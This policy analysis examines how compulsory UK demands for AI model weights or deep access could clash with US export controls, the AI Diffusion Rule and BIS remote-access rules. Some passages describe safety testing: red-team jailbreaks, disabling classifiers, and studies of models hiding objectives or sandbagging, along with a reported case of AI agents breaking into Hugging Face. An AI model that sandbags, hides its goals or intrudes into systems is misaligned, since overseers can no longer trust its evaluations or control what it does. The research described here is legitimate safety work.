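# Conflicts between UK demands for model weights and US export controls and security interests

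## Background: model weights, the two testing institutes and the two governments' powers

British demands for AI models would conflict with American export controls if a UK authority legally required a developer to hand over a model, or to open it to deep inspection, and US law or the US government forbade the developer to comply. So far the conflict is hypothetical, because the British institute that tests advanced models works by agreement with their developers and has no legal power to compel them. In 2026, however, ministers and MPs began seriously discussing compulsory powers, and the US government twice interrupted foreign access to American models. Britain cannot avoid the problem by testing only British models. The most advanced models mostly come from firms headquartered in the United States and China, beyond the UK's jurisdictional reach, according to the Business, Innovation, Science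 and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report of 18 November.

### What a copy of the weights gives its holder

An AI model of the kind at issue consists of a fairly small program and a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training produces these numbers. Software feeds the model text or other data, measures the error in its output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeats the process an enormous number of times. Whatever the model has learned, from French grammar to how to exploit software flaws, is in the weights, which the developer stores as ordinary computer files. A model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which can fit on a portable drive.

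The developers of closed models keep the weights to themselves. Customers send questions over the internet, and the company runs the model on machines it controls and returns only the answers. The company can therefore log every question, filter out dangerous ones, ban users or switch the model off. Someone with a copy of the weights and enough specialised chips to run the model can use it without these controls, retrain it until it no longer refuses harmful requests, and record its internal states as it works. They also get the model without paying for the very expensive training run that produced it.

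A testing institute has legitimate reasons to want some of the same freedoms. Filters hide what a model could do without them, and a company that sees the test questions can learn what the testers are looking for. An institute can get much of this freedom without holding the files, because the developer can let evaluators switch off safeguards, retrain the model or read its internal states on the company's own machines. This is called deep access, as distinct from custody, which means holding a copy on machines the holder controls. The British state would have the means to use a copy if it had one. The AI Security Institute, the UK's testing body, reports priority access to a public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion.

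A developer can quickly end someone's access to a model on its servers, but it cannot disable a copy of the weights that someone else holds. The holder can promise to delete the files, and a contract or a court can reinforce that promise, but nobody can prove that no second copy exists, and a stolen copy keeps working. SCL, a British society for technology law, reports that MPs heard that nobody can reliably recall some models once people have copied them widely. That evidence applies most directly to open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download. A single copy in a guarded government facility is a smaller risk as long as nobody copies it again. Even so, the only dependable time to prevent a transfer is before it happens, which is when export licensing applies.

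### Two institutes that test by agreement

The UK government founded the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The technology secretary renamed it in February 2025 to reflect its work on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons and cyber-attacks (statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2025). Its staff examine how much a model helps an attacker break into computer systems, how well its safeguards resist attempts to get round them, whether it behaves as its makers intended, and whether it could copy itself or evade human control. They had tested over 30 models by April 2026, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). AISI has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and the government announced a further £120 million in October, according to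 The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. On 22 July 2026 the Prime Minister shared out the functions of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had been responsible for AISI, and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). Older descriptions of AISI, including some of its own, still name the former department.

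AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. The AI Directory website describes CAISI as the US government's main contact point for companies on AI testing and research. It also mentions agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic share models for testing before and after release. Those agreements are voluntary too, and the public has not seen them in full. The British and American institutes have also agreed to test models jointly and share access to them. The Commerce Department therefore contains both AISI's closest foreign partner and, in a separate bureau, the officials who license exports.

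### The British power that does not yet exist

A binding notice would replace consent with a legal duty. A minister or regulator issues it in writing under an Act of Parliament, stating what a named company must supply and by when, and the Act sets a penalty for refusal. Ofcom, the communications regulator, already uses such notices to get information from online platforms under the Online Safety Act 2023. An access notice would similarly require a company to give a stated form of access to an AI model.

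AISI has no statutory power to demand access to models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (17 November 2026) that the institute relies on developers' goodwill and that only legislation could change this. The next day, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee included the lack of such powers in its list of ten critical gaps in British AI safety law.

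AISI has achieved a lot by relying on companies' goodwill, but this approach has limits. Anthropic launched its Mythos 5.1 model to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without giving AISI access before release. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which draws on a Financial Times story, says this was the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's models, and gives no confirmed reason. Even when AISI does get access, it cannot control what the company does next. In June a member of the House of Lords complained that AISI had found ways round the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch and that Anthropic had released the model regardless. The minister's reply, in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, confirmed that the tests took place before launch.

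The UK government has moved slowly towards legislation. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament on 8 July that a law could eventually form part of its approach, and noted that AISI already received recent frontier models before deployment, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, warned a committee of senior MPs that AI was nearing a dangerous tipping point. He still only asked AI companies to be transparent and offered AISI's help in evaluating their models, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

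At the start of December 2026, AISI had no statutory power to compel access to a model. The nearest thing to one was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. In October, ministers proposed adding a clause to the Bill that could reach AI firms abroad, but ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still called the Bill "upcoming" on 1 December. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* expects secondary legislation (the detailed rules that ministers make under an Act) and consultation with industry to follow, so passing the Bill would not settle the matter on its own.

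If Parliament creates a general power, AISI may not be the body that holds it. SCL reports that the committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI, with AISI supplying the technical evidence. The regulator would then sign the notice, and AISI's staff would probably run the tests. Ministers do not have to adopt a select committee's recommendations.

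### How export control works

An export control is a law that requires a government licence before listed goods, software or technology can leave the country or reach foreign persons. States have long applied such controls to weapons. They also apply them to "dual-use" items, which have both commercial and military uses and include advanced computing.

The main US statute for dual-use items is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Under the EAR, whether a transfer needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. If a licence is needed, the company applies to BIS, which can grant it, refuse it or attach conditions. A licence requirement is therefore formally weaker than a ban, though for a company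 facing a deadline a slow answer can have the same effect as a refusal.

The EAR reach further than a customs check in two ways. They still apply to an item after it has left America, so a foreign recipient may need permission to pass it on. They also cover technology as well as physical goods, so sending a file can be an export, and showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States can count as a "deemed export". These rules fit the transfer of a model's weights to a British government computer quite naturally, but they fit much less well when a British evaluator types questions into a model that never leaves a Californian data centre.

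The reach of the 2018 Act is open to argument. In November 2026 BIS issued a rule on foreign companies' remote use of advanced AI chips. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule appears to stretch the bureau's authority from the export of chips to the renting out of their computing power, a service that BIS had earlier advised fell outside the EAR. A company that receives a US prohibition therefore cannot assume that the statute supports all of it, but it would take a serious risk by acting on its doubts before a court had ruled.

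### One case and three kinds of American refusal

Suppose Parliament has created a power of access, and a notice under it entitles AISI to an American developer's new model some weeks before release. The developer is willing to provide the model, but the US government refuses to allow it. The outcome depends heavily on the form of that refusal.

It might rely on a published rule. BIS prints its regulations in the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette, where anyone can read them, and they bind every exporter. A developer and the British official drafting the notice can therefore often work out in advance whether the developer needs a licence. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued such a rule for weights, the AI Diffusion Rule, which created an export category for the weights of the most advanced closed models. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the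 rule (Legal 500, *'AI Diffusion' 2.0*, 2026). It formally withdrew the rule through the chip regulation of November 2026, which took effect on 19 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

That newer regulation restricts the supply of chips to data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. It also adds licence requirements for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It does not target Britain. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the regulation as a way to stop buyers evading existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

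The US government might instead send an order to one company. BIS can tell a business, in what lawyers call an is-informed letter, that a particular transfer needs a licence, and this binds the business even if no general rule covers the transfer. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that the November regulation includes a power of this kind for chips. An order to one company can arrive much faster than a regulation, and outsiders may never see its text. A British regulator might then have to take the developer's word for what the order forbids, or ask the US government. In June 2026 the US government singled out one developer's models when it imposed temporary export restrictions that in effect barred foreign users from two Anthropic models.

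Officials might also simply ask developers to withhold their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that in September 2026 the White House asked developers to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and that AISI regained access after 17 days. Ignoring such a request is not an offence, and there is no licence for the developer to apply for. Developers have reason to comply because they want other things from their government, including contracts, permits and a sympathetic hearing on future regulation.

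If a valid US rule or order forbids the transfer and BIS will not license it, a British notice forces the developer in the example to break either American or British law. If the White House has only asked it not to transfer the weights, the developer can obey the notice without breaking any American law, and its legal duty in Britain gives it a reason to do so that AISI's voluntary arrangements never did. A notice would therefore help Britain most when the US has only made a request. That advantage might not last, because BIS can write to a single company without first consulting the public, and officials whose request had failed could try to turn it into an order before the British deadline.

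## What a UK notice could require, from supervised queries to a copy of the weights

The conflict would also depend on what the UK notice required, which could range from answers to typed questions to a copy of the weights. Parliament has not yet decided what a notice could require.

### The October clause

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates the security duties that Britain has placed on its most critical services since 2018. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement of 12 October, Narayan (2026) told MPs that the government could not "rely solely on the companies" building advanced AI to assess its risks, and that ministers would consider how the Bill could better protect essential services. Ministers tabled the new clause on 19 October.

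Published accounts of the clause differ. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes a very broad discretion for ministers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require developers to test their own models, and sanction those that did not comply. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a power to gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own. Smith criticises the clause as too sweeping and Miller thinks it too weak, so each had a reason to stress one side of it. Telecompaper's summary is closer to Miller's account, describing the amendment as a way to help the government learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them recurring. Both accounts could be right, since a clause can grant strong inspection powers that apply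 only after an incident.

A power that depends on an incident would be of little use to AISI for routine testing before release, since an upcoming launch would not trigger it. It might still cover some unreleased models, because a model can do damage while its developer is testing it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Ministers seem unsure where the limits are. Miller reports that when the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

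The Bill would cover foreign developers through their customers. Smith explains that if an energy company or a data centre uses an AI model, both the model and its developer could count as a "critical supplier" to an essential service. An American company with no data centre in Britain could therefore fall under the Bill because a British power company had bought its product. A developer whose model had no such customer, perhaps because it was not yet on sale, would be harder to reach this way.

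It is unclear whether the clause extends to weights, or how it would treat a developer whose own government forbids it to comply. A power to inspect and test does not obviously include a power to take a copy, but inspectors acting under the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which the Bill amends, can already copy documents and information belonging to the operators they oversee. Weights are information in the ordinary sense of the word, so if Parliament extended similar language to AI developers without mentioning weights, a regulator could argue that it had the right to copy them, and a developer would dispute this. The detailed rules that ministers plan to make after the Bill passes could settle the question, and an express exclusion for weights would remove the most serious source of conflict with Washington.

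Developers would also want to know who else might see what they handed over. According to Telecompaper, the government's accompanying commitments would limit the sharing of information abroad to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes alliance (Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). That would still allow sharing with partners in 35 foreign countries. US officials who were content for AISI to examine a model might object to its technical details going to the 34 countries other than their own.

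Smith's main objection is that the clause could slow the arrival of new models in the UK, which depends on foreign ones. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. The figures cover releases under existing rules, so they don't measure how much delay a new inspection power would add. The research does show that developers sometimes keep a model out of a market, which is one lawful way to avoid a notice tied to British customers.

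The House of Lords added the provision on AI agents, and MPs have since debated it, but the Bill was not yet law at the start of December.

### Wider proposals for access

Some members of the Lords had wanted the Bill to go further. An earlier amendment list in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* includes one from Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones that would have added "an AI product or service" to the digital services the Bill regulates. They described it as a probing amendment, which peers use to make a minister explain what a Bill covers, and they wanted to establish whether the definition included generative models. Lord Tarassenko sought three amendments on statutory powers for AISI, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. His proposals would have been much closer to the access notice discussed here than the government's clause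 is.

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted in its November report that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release, or any action when a company and AISI disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee wants developers of designated high-risk systems to substantiate their safety claims and give independent evaluators "meaningful access", as SCL summarises it. A material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment. The proposed safeguards would apply during development as well as after launch, so the regulator could require access to a model months before the public heard of it.

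"Meaningful access" could describe very different arrangements. An evaluator checking whether a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent only needs to send it a good number of queries. One checking whether a model hides its abilities during tests may need to retrain it. A regulator could get meaningful access without any weights leaving the developer, so the phrase does not amount to a demand for custody of the weights.

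The choice of evaluator also matters. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, distinguishes between access for governments, for independent evaluators, and for the security researchers and companies that use models defensively. A notice in favour of AISI would give civil servants access to the model, while one in favour of "independent evaluators" might give access to a private firm with its own staff, clients and computer systems. The US government might trust that firm less than it trusts AISI.

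Like the committee, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group that studies AI and data, wants compulsion. In July it called for a dedicated British regulator able to compel access for testing (MLex, *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group*, 2026). Ministers have been less keen. Shortly before the October clause appeared, Narayan said he was not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, 2026).

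### Seven forms of access

None of the proposals sets out a technical scale of access, but engineers and evaluators distinguish several forms. RUSI's *Secure third party access to frontier AI* (2026) uses a matrix to compare forms of access with the risks they carry. The table below lists forms of access from least to most intrusive.

| Form of access | What reaches the British testers | Where the weights are |
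|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | The model's answers | The developer's servers |
| Queries with safeguards off | Answers that the safeguards would have blocked | The developer's servers |
| Retraining through the developer's servers | Answers from the altered model | The developer's servers |
| Reading internal states | Recordings of the model's internal calculations, or only the results of analysing them | The developer's servers |
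| Work at the developer's site | What visiting staff see, and any notes the developer lets them take away | The developer's servers |
| Sealed environment | Results that both sides have agreed to release | Protected machines, in either country, that neither side can open alone |
| Copy of the weights | The weights themselves | British government machines |

Even the first five forms, in which the weights stay on the developer's servers, can raise questions of export law.

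### Queries, with and without safeguards

Ordinary queries let a tester see the model as a customer or criminal would. That is enough to test whether prompts can get a model to answer requests it normally refuses, and AISI does a lot of this work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how AISI's red team, the staff who simulate attacks, got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The team passes such findings to the companies, which try to fix the problem and report back.

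AISI has also used repeated attacks to measure progress. Its testers look for a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. The time needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The testers still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. These results depend on the human testers' skill and patience. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but testers may fail to find one only because they ran out of time.

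Safeguards also hide what the model can do. When a model refuses to write an attack program, testers cannot tell whether it could write one until the developer removes two kinds of protection. The first is the classifier, a separate program that screens questions and answers for dangerous content. The developer can switch it off for a single account. The second is the model's training to refuse. Removing that requires a different set of weights, usually called a "helpful-only" version, which the developer runs for the testers on its own machines.

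AISI has had both. eWeek reports that in one set of cyber tests in 2026, AISI disabled the providers' cyber classifiers and gave the models internet access to measure their maximum capabilities. The results are therefore weak evidence of what an ordinary customer could do with the same models. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) said the company had given the institutes helpful-only versions and unreleased prototypes of its safeguards. Anthropic described a similar arrangement the same month, in which testers could see the scores its classifiers gave to their messages. The scores help testers tell when an attack is getting closer to success.

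This access has been productive. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that its American counterpart, CAISI, found, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff and almost six times its funding. A notice could secure access but not the expert staff needed to use it.

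### What testers lose without deep access

The best-known case against relying on queries is *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) by Casper, Ezell, Siegmann and colleagues. Testers with "black-box" access see only a model's inputs and outputs, while those with "white-box" access can also see its weights and internal calculations, and alter the model. Drawing mainly on earlier research, the paper argues that black-box testers have to search for failures by trial and error, while white-box testers can guide their search by calculating a gradient. The gradient shows how a small change to each part of the input would alter the output, so testers can follow it towards a harmful answer. The paper also proposed that developers could allow white-box tests through a secure interface without giving the files away.

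Experiments have since strengthened the argument. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. Three teams could study the model's internals and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only query the model and did not find it. This is suggestive, but only one team was limited to queries, and because it lacked both the internals and the training data, the experiment can't show which mattered more.

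Retraining reveals abilities that a model conceals or that its developer has tried to remove. The tester sends the developer a set of examples, the developer's software adjusts a separate copy of the weights to fit them, and the tester questions the altered model. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Che, Casper, Kirk and colleagues tested methods meant to erase dangerous knowledge from models and could undo the best of them with at most 16 steps of further training. They also found that attacks which altered a model's weights or internal states gave a cautious estimate of how well new attacks that only query the model would work. They tested small models with published weights, so the exact figures may not apply to the largest closed models.

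Some evaluators worry that a model could sandbag, or deliberately do badly in a test. AISI staff and their collaborators studied this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team trained a set of models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and another team tried to identify those. Queries did not expose models that convincingly imitated a weaker one. Reading the models' internal states looked more promising at first but also proved unreliable. Retraining worked best at recovering the hidden ability, and sometimes needed only a single correct example. But it also improved some models that had not been underperforming on purpose, so a higher score after retraining did not prove sandbagging.

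A British notice may therefore achieve more by letting testers retrain a model than by letting them inspect its internals, although inspection sounds more intrusive. But to retrain it, testers must send their training examples to an American company, and some of those examples may be secret if the tests cover knowledge of biological or nuclear weapons. The developer can also limit which training methods its servers accept.

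Internal states are the numbers a model produces at each stage of its calculation, whereas its weights stay fixed while it runs. Researchers use internal states to look for signs that a model has recognised a test, or that its stated reasons differ from what drives its answer. Suppose a model has 100 layers and each produces 10,000 numbers for every token, a short piece of text. At two bytes per number, that is two megabytes per token. Recording all the internal states for one million tokens, about as much text as several long novels, would take two terabytes, as much as the weights of a very large model. Testers can avoid moving this data by sending their analysis program to the developer, which runs it alongside the model and returns only the results. This sends much less information across the border while keeping most of the scientific value.

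Visiting the developer's premises solves some of these problems. British staff can work directly with the company's engineers and use tools that are too sensitive to connect to the internet. But the developer controls the building, the computers and the visitors' passes, and can watch everything the visitors do. A sealed environment is meant to give the two sides more equal control. Special hardware keeps the weights encrypted and runs only programs that both sides have approved, so the developer cannot read the test questions and the testers cannot remove the model. This suits tests that evaluators can write in advance, but it is awkward for exploratory work, where each result suggests a new experiment that needs its own approval.

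Evaluators need more than access to the model. Charnock and colleagues, in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), treat information about the model and time to test it as separate matters. A notice should cover both. AISI could learn less from a week with the weights and no documents than from a month of good remote access with the developer's engineers on call.

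### The size and the uses of a copy

Transferring a copy of a model's weights is physically easy. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has about 1.05 trillion weights. Each takes up one or two bytes, depending on how precisely the developer stores it, so the file is about 1.05 or 2.1 terabytes. A connection that carries one gigabit per second would move the larger file in about four hours and 40 minutes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their closed models, so outsiders cannot do the same calculation for them.

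Using the copy takes much more equipment. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the 2.1-terabyte version in memory takes 27 of them. Retraining all the weights by the usual method needs about 16 bytes per weight, because for each weight the software also stores a gradient, a more precise copy and two running averages. That comes to 16.8 terabytes, or 210 chips, not counting memory for the text the model is learning from. The British government could afford this, but it would be paying for work the developer's servers can already do.

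A copy of the weights would also leave out the classifiers that screen a product's questions and answers, the instructions the developer places before each conversation, and the tools the model can use. AISI therefore could not test a commercial chatbot's safeguards from the weights alone. It would need the rest of the developer's software, or the ordinary account it started with.

A developer can support all the tests described here on its own machines, without handing over the weights, if it is willing to remove safeguards, allow retraining and run the testers' analysis programs. A copy of the weights would let AISI test a model without the company seeing the questions, though a sealed environment might allow that too. It would also let AISI continue testing after the developer or the US government had withdrawn access.

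Permanence matters because the current arrangements are fragile. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release but did not receive Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. In October, when AISI was again evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. However, a copy of one model gives no access to the next, so keeping the previous version's weights would not have helped AISI assess Mythos 5.1. Britain would need a new copy for every important release and would face the same American objection each time.

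Britain's case for keeping a copy is strongest after an incident, because investigators may want to examine the exact version that caused the harm and the developer may already have changed or retired it. Even then, a notice could order the developer to preserve that version unaltered on its own servers and let AISI examine it there. Britain would rely on the company to keep the right files, but could check them against a digital fingerprint recorded at the start. It would still have no way to keep its access if the US government later told the company to shut the investigators out.

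## When handing over weights or access is an export under US law

Sending a copy of a model's weights from the United States to a British government computer is an export under American law, but letting British testers query the model on the developer's American servers generally is not. Most exports need no licence, though, and since 19 November 2026 no published American rule has specifically required one for model weights. The rule that did, ECCN 4E091, was in the regulations for 22 months, but in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the US government announced that it would not enforce it. The rule remains the fullest public statement of how the US government would control weights and on what terms it would let an ally hold them.

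### What counts as an export

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover only items that are "subject to the EAR". Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* lists four groups: items of American origin, items that leave the United States, foreign-made items with more than a minimal share of American content, and certain foreign-made items that come directly from American technology or production equipment. Weights trained in California remain of American origin wherever the file goes.

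To export an item is to send or take it out of the United States by any means, so uploading model weights to London is an export, just as shipping chips there is. A reexport sends an item from one foreign country to another, as AISI would do if it sent the weights to a partner in Canada. The regulations also cover a "transfer (in-country)", a change in an item's user or use within one foreign country. AISI would make such a transfer if it gave the weights to a private evaluator in Manchester.

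A company can also export technology or source code without sending a file. It "releases" them when it lets a foreign person inspect an item in a way that reveals them, or passes them on to a foreign person in speech or writing. A release inside the United States is a deemed export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. If AISI sent an Indian citizen, in Britain on a temporary visa, to work at a developer's office in San Francisco, showing her controlled technology would be a deemed export to India.

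Deemed exports cover technology and source code, which people write and read, but not object code, which machines run. BIS classified weights as technology under 4E091 (the E stands for technology). The repeal removed that classification, so a developer could now argue that a weights file is closer to object code, since nobody can read it, and that showing it to a British visitor in San Francisco is not an export. Sending the file to London would be an export either way.

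Technology and software fall outside the EAR once they are published, meaning that the public can get them and is free to pass them on. Posting a file for anyone to download is enough. Some models with downloadable weights may not qualify, because whether they count as published depends on their licence terms, as Mondaq points out. A developer that gives weights only to approved applicants and forbids sharing has probably not published them.

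Sending or storing unclassified technology or software is also not an export if it stays strongly encrypted from the sender to the intended recipient and nobody deliberately stores it in Russia or a country under a US arms embargo. An American developer could therefore keep an encrypted backup in London. It could not use the same exclusion to give AISI a working copy, because handing over a decryption key needs the same permission as handing over the contents. Sealed environments are a harder case because the weights would reach Britain encrypted and no AISI employee would hold the key, but the hardware would have to decrypt them there to run the model. A developer would be wise to ask BIS about such a system before building it.

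### Using a model without receiving it

BIS addressed remote use in three advisory opinions, which are published letters applying the regulations to a described set of facts. In 2009 it concluded that letting customers run calculations on a company's computers over the internet was outside the EAR because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", in a passage quoted by WilmerHale. In 2011 it advised that such a provider did not need deemed-export licences for the foreign technicians who maintained its machines, since the provider was not the exporter of its customers' data. In 2014 it advised that letting customers abroad use a program on an American server without downloading it was not an export of the program, provided the company did not also send them the software, its source code or controlled technology.

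An AISI tester who types questions into a model in an American data centre is in much the same position as the customers in the 2014 opinion. Switching off the safeguards or retraining the model does not change this, because the weights stay on the developer's machines. BIS kept to this approach in January 2025, when it controlled where companies could store the most advanced weights but put no new restrictions on using the models through applications or programming interfaces.

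Remote testing can still involve an export, because the model's answers cross the border. Under the EAR, "technology" includes information needed to develop or produce a controlled item. If a model with its safeguards off gave a tester in London unpublished instructions for making such an item, the developer might have exported the instructions even though the model never left California. Most answers rework published material, which the EAR do not cover, but testers checking for dangerous new knowledge are looking for answers that might not be public.

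Testers could also use recordings of a model's internal states to work out its weights. Much of a model's calculation consists of multiplying a list of numbers, x, by a table of weights, W, to give a new list, y. Someone who records x and y for enough tokens can solve the equations y = Wx for W. If the table has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, 10,000 sufficiently varied tokens are enough in principle, though rounding errors would make more necessary. A developer that sent AISI complete recordings might therefore be exporting its weights in another form. It could avoid this by running AISI's analysis programs itself and returning only the results.

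Developers cannot treat the three opinions as permanent protection. BIS wrote them to explain its reading of the regulations, and it can change that reading. An October 2023 rule restricted the export of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, and many companies assumed that a Chinese firm could still rent time on chips in Malaysia. In November 2026 BIS stated that the rule had covered such arrangements all along, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS also advised companies that had broken the rule under this reading to report themselves, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) by the American law firm Holland & Knight.

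That dispute concerned chips and Chinese customers, so it does not make a British tester's questions an export. In the November rule, BIS also tied the restrictions to a physical item, the chips that supply the computing power. Its authority over remote use alone is doubtful. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the statute to remote access, and that the bill has not become law. In June 2026, the US government nevertheless treated foreign access to two Anthropic models as an export.

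### The January 2025 control on weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the first American export control on model weights in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. BIS reasoned that rivals could often find or reconstruct a model's design and code, but could not produce the weights without thousands of advanced chips. It also argued that a single theft could give a terrorist group permanent use of the model. BIS wrote that some risk remained even when the recipient was a vetted organisation in an allied country with strong export controls, which was a mild version of the American objection to British custody.

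The control covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, which are single calculations such as additions or multiplications. A common estimate for the operations in a training run is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens in the training data. By that estimate, a model with one trillion weights would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. The run would take a little over three months on 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips working at 40% of their maximum speed. Later training, such as fine-tuning, counted towards the total, but collecting and preparing the data did not.

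BIS used the number of training operations as a rough measure of a model's capability and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. It did not control weaker models because their weights were already in many countries and foreign developers could supply similar ones. According to Mondaq, BIS did not believe any model had reached the threshold when it issued the rule.

Published weights were exempt, and so were closed models trained with fewer operations than it would take to train a model as capable as the best published one. As open models improved, older closed models would have become exempt. Developers could judge this themselves or ask BIS, and could rely on a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) and the Department of Energy. The US institute, AISI's partner, would therefore have helped decide which weights needed a licence before they could be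 sent to AISI. The exemption would rarely have covered the newest closed models, which are the ones AISI most wants to test.

All other weights above the threshold needed a licence for every destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in one passage of its introduction that it would presume against every application, and in another that it would presume in favour of applications for a group of trusted destinations. The binding text applied the presumption of denial only to recipients with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, outside that group. The group was the United States, Britain and 17 other places, including France, Japan and Taiwan.

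BIS also claimed authority over weights that companies trained abroad. The rule covered any model above the threshold that was trained in a foreign data centre on advanced chips or servers subject to the EAR. American technology is so common in advanced chips that the rule would have covered most large models trained in Europe. Fine-tuning a foreign model later on other chips would not have exempted it.

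The rule would have placed fewer restrictions on AISI staff who examined weights at a developer's American offices. It required no licence for a deemed export of weights to a permanent employee of an organisation headquartered in a trusted country, so an Indian citizen on AISI's permanent staff could have examined the weights in San Francisco on the same terms as her British colleagues.

### Whether AISI could have used the exception for allies

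BIS created a licence exception for trusted destinations, which let developers send controlled weights to "entities" there without applying for a licence. BIS did not state whether "entities" included governments, but the rest of the rule suggests that it did. Another exception in the same rule, for chip manufacturing, was open only to "private sector" users, which BIS defined to exclude people acting for foreign governments and companies that those governments control. The exception for trusted destinations had no such limit. BIS also wrote of "government entities" elsewhere in the rule, so it plainly did not use "entities" to mean only companies. AISI, a British government body based in London, therefore very probably qualified, though a cautious developer might have asked BIS for confirmation.

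The exception did not require the developer to tell BIS about the transfer in advance. BIS wanted certificates from buyers of advanced chips, but for weights the developer only had to keep records and make sure that the recipient's storage was secure enough. A British notice demanding a copy would therefore not have conflicted with export law, as long as AISI had a secure enough facility to store it.

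To meet that condition, the building would have had to satisfy the standard that the US government applies to cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data, and nine further controls. An assessor recognised by the American cloud programme had to certify this every year and make the result available to BIS. The server rooms could not have windows, and the site needed either guards on patrol at all hours or an alarm system with a response time of 15 minutes. Staff needed vetting, and nobody who had worked for the Chinese government or armed forces could enter unescorted. Britain could have met these conditions, but only by letting an American-approved assessor into a British government facility each year.

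The technical conditions would also have restricted what AISI could do with its copy. AISI would have had to store the weights on devices that no other organisation used, which ruled out the shared disks of a public supercomputer. The Bureau of Industry and Security required limits on how fast data could leave every system connected to the weights. If a connection was fast enough to leak the whole file within six months, users could reach the weights only through a narrow interface, such as one for asking questions or fine-tuning.

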